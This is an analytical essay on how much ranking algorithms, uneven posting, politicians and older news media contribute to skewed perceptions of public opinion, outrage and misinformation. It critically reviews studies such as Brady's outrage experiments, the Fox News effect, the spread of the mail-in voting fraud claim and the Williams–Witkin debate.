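Ranking can add to the error. Suppose, as an invented example, that 5% of users hold a hostile view. They post four times as often as other people and have twice as many followers, and ranking gives each of their posts 1.5 times the exposure it would otherwise get.

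| What is included | Hostile users' share of what people see |
|---|---|
| Nothing: equal posting, equal audiences, no ranking | 5% |
| More frequent posting | 17% |
| More frequent posting and larger audiences | 30% |
| More frequent posting, larger audiences and ranking | 39% |

Switching to a chronological feed would cut the hostile users' share from 39% to 30%, which removes about a quarter of the error. If everyone posted equally often and had equally many followers, the same ranking would raise their share only from 5% to 7%. Ranking has a larger effect in the actual feed because it multiplies the advantage these users already have from posting more and having more followers.

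The real proportions are unknown, but the 2023 experiment on X gives some idea. Political activists wrote more than a fifth of the posts in chronological feeds, and ranking added about six percentage points. Activists are surely a much smaller share of Americans than that, so most of their overrepresentation remained when posts appeared in date order. Ranking may matter more for tone, since Milli and colleagues found that political posts in the ranked feed were much angrier. It may also have helped activists gain their followers, an effect that comparisons with a chronological feed can't show.

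Engagement is even harder to interpret. In an Arabic-language discussion of Hezbollah on X, the top 1% of 8,148 accounts received 61.5% of all engagement, according to *The Structure of Participation and Attention in Arabic-Language Hezbollah Discourse on X* (2026). Frequent posting, large followings, ranking and readers' own interests could all have contributed to this concentration.

No study has separated the effects of posting, audiences and ranking on what people think others believe. Researchers could start from *RTs != Endorsements* (2024), which distinguishes the accounts people follow, those that post and those that appear in feeds. A full test would measure how common a view is in each of these groups and in the population, then ask the users who see those feeds how common they think it is.

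### Reading more anger than the writer felt

Readers can misjudge the emotion behind individual posts. Northwestern University's *People online might not be as outraged as you think* (2023) describes a study by William Brady and colleagues in which people who had tweeted about American politics reported, within 15 minutes of posting, how outraged and how happy they had felt while writing. The researchers then showed the tweets to 650 others, who generally overestimated the writers' outrage but judged their happiness more accurately.

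Some writers may have sounded angrier than they felt, in which case readers understood the tweet correctly but were wrong about how angry the writer was. In comments carried by Nordot, Brady said that early data suggest exaggeration by writers can't fully explain the result, but that the study wasn't designed to separate exaggeration from misreading.

Brady and colleagues also showed people artificial feeds and asked how outraged the platform's users were in general. Northwestern says that one feed contained more outraged tweets and the other more neutral ones. Silver (2023), in *SIPPS 2023 Journal Club*, says more precisely that one feed used tweets whose outrage readers had overestimated a lot, and the other used tweets where they had overestimated it only a little. People who saw the first feed thought that users in general were much more outraged. They also considered outraged tweets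 more acceptable, although they still rated them as less appropriate than neutral ones.

Carriere (2026), in *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"*, found duplicated data in three of the five studies, corrected the mistake and still reproduced all the reported effects. The effects are therefore unlikely to be the result of a computing error, though the reanalysis didn't test them in a new experiment.

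The results support one step in the case against ranking, which is that changing which posts people see can change what they think about everyone else. But the researchers chose the tweets to make the two feeds differ, so the gap between a platform's ranked and chronological feeds could be much smaller.

Goldenberg and Willer point out in *Amplification of emotion on social media* that exaggeration can enter when people express emotions, when readers interpret them and when readers judge the whole group. A chronological feed would still contain exaggerated posts, and readers could still overestimate how angry the writers were.

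### The funhouse mirror

In *Inside the funhouse mirror factory*, Robertson, del Rosario and Van Bavel (2024) combine the evidence on who posts with psychological research on how people judge what is normal. They argue that the norms people see on social media are often more extreme than those offline. This can cause pluralistic ignorance, in which people wrongly think that few others share their views, and false polarization, in which they think society is more divided than it is.

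Van Bavel restated the argument in October 2026 and put more of the blame on platforms, which he says "have amplified a small subset of extreme voices". He would be less worried if the posts people see were like a poll of a representative sample. In an interview described in Sustainable Media Center's *The Funhouse Mirror*, he said that both users and platforms are responsible. One of his main pieces of evidence was that about 10% of accounts produce 97% of political posts, which matches Pew's figure from 2018–19. This is good evidence that feeds give a distorted picture of what people think. But it measures who posts rather than the effect of ranking, so the distortion it describes would also exist in a chronological feed.

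Van Bavel also said that he is almost never trolled on LinkedIn, even when he posts the same studies there as on X. He suggested that LinkedIn's algorithm doesn't reward people for joining in attacks and that the site promotes experts. But he also cited its content moderation and how easy it is to find a user's employer. This is one person's experience, so it can't show how much of the difference comes from ranking.

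People can also misjudge public opinion for reasons unrelated to social media. A review by Fernbach (2022) attributes false polarization partly to thinking in rigid categories and oversimplifying other people's views.

### Guessing how many people post harmful content

*Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content* (Lee, Neumann and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest measurements of the error. Across three surveys, 1,090 Americans read how earlier research had defined harmful content and then guessed what share of users had posted it. On average, they thought that about 41% of active Reddit accounts had posted a severely toxic comment during an 18-month period, when 3.1% had. In one of the surveys, participants thought on average that 47% of Facebook users had shared false news, while the earlier research had found 8.5%.

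Participants greatly overestimated how many accounts had posted toxic comments, but they were much more accurate about how much content those accounts produced. The 3.1% of Reddit accounts that had posted toxic comments produced 33% of everything on the site, toxic or not, and participants in the first survey guessed 38%. Unequal posting could lead people to overestimate the number of these accounts even without any ranking.

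The size of the error depends heavily on the definition of toxic. The original research counted a comment only if software predicted that 90% of people would find it severely toxic. Lee and colleagues recalculated the actual share with lower cut-offs:

| Predicted share of people who would find the comment severely toxic | Accounts with at least one such comment |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3.1% |
| 80% | 13.9% |
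| 70% | 20.6% |
| 60% | 29.4% |
| 50% | 33.1% |

The average guess was more than 13 times the true figure under the strictest definition but only 1.25 times under the loosest. Lee and colleagues reply that participants understood the strict definition, because in the second survey they could tell which of 20 sample comments met it. But recognising a severely toxic comment is easier than estimating how many others fall just short of the cut-off. People do overestimate the number of toxic users, but the 13-fold figure is the most dramatic estimate of how much.

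It is also unclear how much of this error comes from feeds. Time spent on Reddit or on social media in general was not significantly associated with accuracy, which fits poorly with the idea that people get the wrong number from feeds. By contrast, Silver reports that in Brady and colleagues' study, social media use was related to how much people overestimated outrage. Lee and colleagues mention two other possible causes, negative news coverage and a general tendency to overestimate small groups. *Bias Reduction in Social Networks through Agent-Based Simulations* (2024) describes an experiment in which people saw a grid of faces and later overestimated how many belonged to a minority group, even though the grid had shown them the correct proportion.

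### Does correcting the error change attitudes?

In Lee and colleagues' third survey, 611 people read either the true figures or a short history of Reddit. Those who read the true figures felt more positive, saw less moral decline in the United States, and had a more accurate idea of how many other Americans want less harmful content online. They did not become significantly less cynical or more trusting of people in general. They also read that most people never share toxic content, so some of the improvement in mood may come from hearing good news.

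Corrections have also worked on subjects other than social media. Isenberg and Brauer (2024) told Americans about polls showing that most of the country supports diversity. Their two experiments, with 723 people, suggest that learning this makes people support diversity initiatives more and behave more inclusively. *Breaking false polarization* reports that accurate information about other people's views reduced worry about polarization over immigration in the Netherlands.

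These results suggest that people's beliefs about others can be easier to change than their own political loyalties, which barely moved when researchers altered their feeds. But the participants in Lee and colleagues' experiment answered questions soon after reading the correction, and the correction didn't change what they would see the next time they opened an app. In The Daily Northwestern's *Kellogg Prof. William Brady talks new study about moral outrage on Twitter* (2023), Brady said that people often fall for biases they already know about. He was testing two-minute explainer videos but thought platforms would have to change too.

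## How much comes from politicians and older news media?

Lee and colleagues say negative news coverage may be one reason Americans think so many social media users are toxic. Newspapers, broadcasters and politicians misled people long before any platform ranked a feed, so they may be responsible for some of what people blame on algorithms.

In *The fin de siècle newspaper proprietor*, a cartoon from March 1894, Frederick Burr Opper drew reporters rushing stories to a rich newspaper owner, one of them carrying a sheet marked "fake news". William Randolph Hearst's New York Journal and its rivals, known as the yellow press, depended heavily on street sales, so they too had reason to publish whatever got a reaction. On 15 February 1898, the American warship Maine exploded in Havana harbour, killing more than 260 people. Within two days, before any investigation was complete, the Journal announced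 on its front page that an enemy had destroyed the ship. A US Navy study in 1976 concluded that a fire on board was the more likely cause.

The fairness doctrine later required American broadcasters to cover controversial subjects in a balanced way. The Reagan administration ended it in 1987. Williams notes that Rush Limbaugh's conservative radio show went national the following year and the cable channels Fox News and MSNBC launched in the 1990s.

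### Fox News, town by town

Fox News launched in October 1996, and cable companies added it in some towns years before others. *The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) used this difference in timing to compare voting in 9,256 towns. Between the 1996 and 2000 presidential elections, the Republican share of the vote rose 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns that had the channel than in towns that didn't. The researchers estimated that Fox News persuaded between 3% and 28% of its viewers to vote Republican, depending on how they measured the audience. The effect on vote share is small, but a margin of 537 votes in Florida decided the 2000 presidential election.

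Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, studied Fox News's effect on voting by using the fact that people watch a channel more when it has a low number on their cable system. Where a lower channel number led people to watch Fox News for an extra 2.5 minutes a week, the Republican vote share was about 0.3 percentage points higher.

Both studies measured votes, not false beliefs, and a channel can change votes without saying anything untrue. But they compared whole communities over years, so they could detect effects that spread through conversation or built up slowly. The experiments on ranked feeds changed what individuals saw for only a few weeks or months. This difference in methods may partly explain why studies found that Fox News changed votes and that Facebook's ranking did not change attitudes.

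Editors also don't need a recommendation algorithm to learn what attracts readers. The online publisher Upworthy tested its headlines by showing randomly chosen versions to visitors on its own website. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed about 105,000 of these versions, which had drawn 5.7 million clicks. In a headline of average length, each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, or from 1,000 clicks to 1,023. Upworthy relied heavily on Facebook for its audience, so its visitors may not be typical newspaper readers. But they were choosing between headlines on Upworthy's website, so their preference for negative words did not depend on a ranked feed.

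### How a claim about mail-in voting spread

On 23 September 2020, a reporter asked President Trump whether there would be a peaceful transfer of power after the election. Trump replied that "the ballots are a disaster", repeating a months-old claim that voting by mail would lead to widespread fraud. Investigations by academics and journalists had found that such fraud was rare and extremely unlikely to decide a national election.

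Benkler, Tilton and colleagues (2020), in *Mail-In Voter Fraud*, traced the claim through more than 55,000 online news stories, five million tweets and 75,000 public Facebook posts from March to August 2020. They compared three models of how such a belief spreads:

- **Social media dominates.** Trolls, fake news sites and other outsiders plant falsehoods directly in users' minds.
- **Social media leads.** Falsehoods start online, and politicians and news organisations then carry them to a wider public.
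- **Mass media leads.** Politicians and news organisations decide what people talk about, and social media mostly recirculates it.

The mass-media model fitted best. Attention to the claim rose and fell at almost the same times across news stories, Twitter and Facebook. Most peaks followed something Trump did, such as tweeting, holding a press briefing or giving Fox News an interview. Republican Party and campaign staff often made the same claim at the same times, which suggests an organised effort.

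Benkler and colleagues also blame the habits of professional journalism. Reporters treat whatever a president says as news and look for dramatic headlines, so Trump could get coverage whenever he wanted. Reporters also try not to take sides, which made many reluctant to call the claim false. The researchers think this kept people with little political knowledge confused.

A Pew poll published that September shows how much belief in the claim varied with where people got their news:

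| Group | Called fraud a major problem with mail-in voting |
|---|---|
| All Republicans | 43% |
| Republicans who relied only on Fox News or talk radio | 61% |
| All Democrats | 11% |
| Democrats who relied only on outlets such as CNN, NPR and The New York Times | 4% |

Because people choose their news, the poll can't show that Fox News caused the belief. Many Republicans who watch only Fox would probably have believed Trump anyway. The timing of the peaks is better evidence about where the claim came from.

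The study's conclusion that social media played only a secondary role depends on how one classifies Trump's tweets. His Twitter account was at the centre of the researchers' map of links between sources, and they count his tweets as statements by a politician that reached the public mainly through the press. A critic of platforms could count the same tweets as social media. An interviewee in The UnPopulist objects more generally to treating Fox News and social media as separate, arguing that they are increasingly integrated.

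Benkler and colleagues also counted stories and posts, not views, so they couldn't tell how much ranking increased exposure to the claim. They acknowledge that social media has led in other cases, most clearly when videos of police shootings changed the national debate. But people didn't need an algorithm to discover this falsehood, one of the most consequential of recent years, because the president announced it repeatedly and news organisations reported it.

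Research on social media can miss falsehoods from politicians. The studies of Facebook in 2020 identified untrustworthy sources by their strikes from fact-checkers, but Meta did not let fact-checkers check active politicians. A politician's page could therefore repeat a false claim many times without being counted as an untrustworthy source. In an MIT Sloan article, David Rand criticises Meta's ban and notes that people are more likely to believe claims from politicians they support.

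### Hiding politicians' posts

If politicians are a major source of false beliefs, hiding their posts should make people's beliefs more accurate. *The Elite Effect* (Jaidka, Lelkes and colleagues, 2026) tested this during the 2024 US election campaign with an app that showed people their X feeds and could hide certain posts. For one group, the app hid posts by leading political figures. For a second group, it also hid posts that mentioned those figures. A control group saw its usual feed. The study lasted about four weeks, and 648 people completed the final survey.

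These are the estimated effects in standard deviations, from the *Supplementary Materials for The Elite Effect*:

| Outcome | Politicians' posts hidden | Posts mentioning them hidden too |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of international news | +0.48 | +0.32 |
| Knowledge of US news | +0.28 | +0.24 |
| Susceptibility to political rumours | −0.42 | −0.42 |
| Susceptibility to misleading headlines with images | −0.66 | −0.68 |
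| Affective polarization | +0.14 (not significant) | +0.10 (not significant) |

The effects on susceptibility are very large for this kind of research. The smallest is ten times the effect of staying off Facebook for the six weeks before the 2020 election, which improved people's ability to tell true stories from false ones by 0.042 standard deviations.

The study's design gives reason to doubt that hiding politicians' posts had such large effects. The team recruited the control group in an earlier phase, then randomly assigned later participants to lose either only politicians' posts or also posts about politicians. Because the control group was not randomly assigned, the people who joined later, closer to the election, may have differed from it in other ways.

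The groups did differ before the experiment. On the test that paired headlines with images, the control group averaged 2.54, and the other groups averaged 3.06 and 3.03. The reported effect on that test is between 0.4 and 0.5 points on the same scale, about as large as the initial gap. Because the researchers measured changes in scores, they would have found much the same result if the higher-scoring groups had simply drifted back towards the control group's level. Jaidka and colleagues also write that higher scores on this test mean greater accuracy, yet they interpret a fall as an improvement. They may have reversed the scale before analysing it, but they don't explain the discrepancy.

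The evidence for a drop in exposure to unreliable content is also mixed. Using a statistical model, the team estimated a drop of almost six percentage points. But in the raw totals, low-credibility posts made up about 3.9% of what the control group saw, and 3.8% and 3.9% of what the other groups saw. People in those groups also used X less, so some of the benefit could have come from seeing less of it overall.

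Some checks are more reassuring. About half of the participants dropped out, but at similar rates in each group. When the team compared only 334 people who took part at overlapping times, the effects on susceptibility to misinformation were still between 0.5 and 0.6 standard deviations, but the effect on knowledge of US news disappeared. The experiment is a good reason to run a larger one in which everyone joins at the same time, but it is weak evidence for an effect of the size reported.

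In two related experiments, researchers paid X users to unfollow highly partisan influencers. According to *Unfollowing hyperpartisan social media influencers durably reduces out-party animosity*, feelings towards the opposing party improved by 23.5% compared with a control group, and the change lasted at least six months. Jaidka and colleagues found no such change after hiding politicians from people's feeds. Perhaps influencers provoke more hostility than politicians do, or perhaps agreeing to unfollow someone influences people's attitudes in a way that having their feed filtered does not.

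### Williams's case against blaming platforms

In *Scapegoating the Algorithm*, the philosopher Dan Williams argues that social media is not the main cause of America's difficulty in agreeing on basic facts. Part of his case is that the problem is older than social media. A 1964 study estimated that about 70% of American voters couldn't say which party controlled Congress, and false rumours fuelled panics from the Salem witch trials to the fear of satanic cults in the late twentieth century. The political scientist Joe Uscinski and colleagues found no systematic evidence in four analyses that conspiracy belief had risen.

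Williams thinks three things have nevertheless got worse: political polarization, trust in institutions, and the role of conspiracy theories among political leaders. For polarization, Williams relies largely on two studies led by the economist Levi Boxell. One found that between 1996 and 2016, polarization grew most among older Americans, the group least likely to use social media. The other tracked affective polarization in twelve wealthy countries over four decades. Affective polarization rose most in the United States, where the increase began long before social media, and fell in half of the countries even as people there started using the same platforms.

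The comparison of countries is strong evidence that social media does not polarize people everywhere. It is weaker evidence about the United States, because social media's effects can depend on local conditions. Ranking that rewards hostility might do more damage in a country with two hostile parties and a partisan cable channel for each. The age comparison is also limited, because older people who never open X may still watch politicians and presenters who spend hours on it.

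Williams also argues that social media can't easily explain why the problems are concentrated on the political right. More than 60% of Republicans believe that fraud decided the 2020 election, whereas roughly 30–40% of liberal voters believe in election fraud when their own side loses. Williams writes that platforms "do not run different algorithms for liberal and conservative users". Williams puts more weight on education, because universities, science and the press have become associated with graduates who vote Democratic and have lost the trust of many conservatives.

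The argument about algorithms is the weakest part of the case, because the same software can affect two groups differently if they follow different accounts or react to different posts. On X, switching on the ranked feed moved users' opinions to the right, and most of the shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents.

Finally, the case relies on experiments on social media, including the Meta studies of 2020, that found small effects or none. Williams adds an experiment that randomly assigned about 40,000 Facebook users and 26,000 Instagram users to see or not see political adverts for six weeks. It found no detectable effect on knowledge, polarization or turnout. Garrett's two panel studies have since added support, finding no significant link between platform use and a declining ability to tell true claims from false ones.

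Williams claims only "a moderately strong degree of confidence" that social media is not the primary driver, and accepts that it may amplify fringe voices and speed up existing trends. In another essay, Williams (2025) argues that social media's main effect has been to reveal popular views that editors and other gatekeepers used to keep out of public debate. This is plausible for views such as opposition to immigration, which were common long before Facebook. But the people who post most about politics are very unlike the general public, so a feed can reveal a view and still greatly exaggerate how many people hold it.

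### Witkin's reply

Nathan Witkin answered Williams in *The Case Against Social Media Is Stronger Than You Think*, published in Arachne in 2025. Some of its arguments first appeared in a longer essay, *The Leviathan, the Hand, and the Maelstrom*, which treats social media and the smartphone as a new institution, not just a new technology. In this institution, people exchange attention for posts, and nearly all public communication has to compete for that attention.

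Witkin mainly objects to the comparisons researchers make. Most studies compare heavy and light users at a time when nearly everyone is on social media, or ask a few people to change their habits for a few weeks. Neither comparison shows how a society with social media differs from the one that existed before it. Witkin gives the example of a teenager who gives up social media while their friends keep scrolling. The teenager may see those friends no more often than before, even if social media has greatly reduced face-to-face socialising for the whole group.

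The same reasoning applies to politics and limits what Garrett's study can show. Both panels began long after social media had become common in the United States, so if it had made everyone somewhat worse at recognising falsehoods, a comparison based on differences in individual use could miss it.

Witkin also cites a study of 2,774 Americans in which greater adoption of social media in 2009 was associated with less direct social contact in 2011, but not in 2010. The researchers concluded that social media does not displace socialising, whereas Witkin thinks the effect took two years to appear. That is possible, but people are more likely to find an effect by chance if they can choose the delay after seeing the data.

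Witkin's reply to Williams also questions affective polarization as a measure. That measure captures hostility between loyal Democrats and loyal Republicans, but a growing number of Americans call themselves independents and are hostile to politics in general. A person who came to despise both parties equally would show no affective polarization. Witkin also proposes that social media radicalizes elites, who then change politics for everyone, including people who have never had an account. An interview in The Ink's *high on their own supply* suggests something similar about people who distribute media, who increasingly share an information environment with their audiences.

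If the theory about elites is right, then evidence that false claims come from politicians is not evidence that platforms played no part. But the theory needs its own evidence, such as a comparison of politicians' statements before and after they became heavy users of social media.

Finally, Witkin doubts that the economy or global problems explain Americans' discontent over the past fifteen years, because their incomes and wealth have grown since the 2008 financial crisis and most people give global problems a low priority. Witkin accepts that the crisis itself played a role, but thinks social media mattered more.

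These objections weaken the evidence that social media is harmless, but they don't provide equally good evidence that it is harmful. Smartphones, social media and streaming spread while politics was changing for many other reasons, so comparing 2005 with 2025 can't isolate the effect of social media, or of ranking in particular. Boxell's study of twelve countries avoids Witkin's main objection because it follows whole societies from before social media arrived to after. Witkin would have to rely on the argument that affective polarization is the wrong thing to measure.

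### Symptom or cause?

In a 2026 exchange in the journal American Psychologist, Altay and Mercier described misinformation as a symptom of deeper problems in society. On this view, people who already distrust institutions look for stories that justify their distrust, and removing the stories would leave the distrust in place.

In *Misinformation is both a symptom and a cause*, Tay, van der Linden and colleagues (2026) reply that problems in society make people more likely to believe misinformation, and that misinformation makes those problems worse. They argue that researchers should therefore count its indirect effects as well as its direct ones.

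A simple calculation shows what counting both would involve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a campaign of false stories directly raises belief in misinformation by 10 points. Each extra point of belief raises distrust of institutions by 0.5 points, and each extra point of distrust raises belief by 0.4. The total effect on belief is then:

total = direct effect ÷ (1 − 0.5 × 0.4) = 10 ÷ 0.8 = 12.5

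A study that measured only the direct effect would miss a fifth of the total and a 6.25-point rise in distrust. If both links were 0.9, the total would be about 53 points, and the direct effect would be less than a fifth of it. Tay and colleagues are surely right that influence can run both ways, but how much this matters depends on the strength of the links. The null results from the Facebook experiments suggest that the link from exposure to belief is weak over a few months.

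The claim about mail-in voting illustrates both positions. Many Republicans were ready to believe it because they were loyal to Trump and distrusted the press. Believing it then gave them a reason to reject an election result, which is a serious problem in itself.

### What the history can prove

Falsehoods spread widely through the yellow press and talk radio without ranked feeds. Ranking may still have added to misinformation, but these examples don't show how much.

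Trends over time are more informative. If affective polarization in the United States grew steadily from 1978 to 2020, as the estimate cited by Allcott and colleagues implies, about three-fifths of the increase came before Facebook launched in 2004, so social media can't have caused it. Social media could have caused at most the other two-fifths, unless polarization would have fallen without it. The causes of the earlier growth presumably continued after 2004, so social media's actual share is probably smaller. No comparable data exist for exposure to false claims, because nobody measured what share of newspaper and radio stories was false in 1898 or 1988.

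Dividing the blame between politicians, editors and algorithms is even harder because they now influence one another. Some European parties and American newspapers seem to have changed what they posted in response to how Facebook ranks posts. A party may therefore choose the tone of an attack advert partly to rank well in social media feeds, even when most voters see the advert on television.
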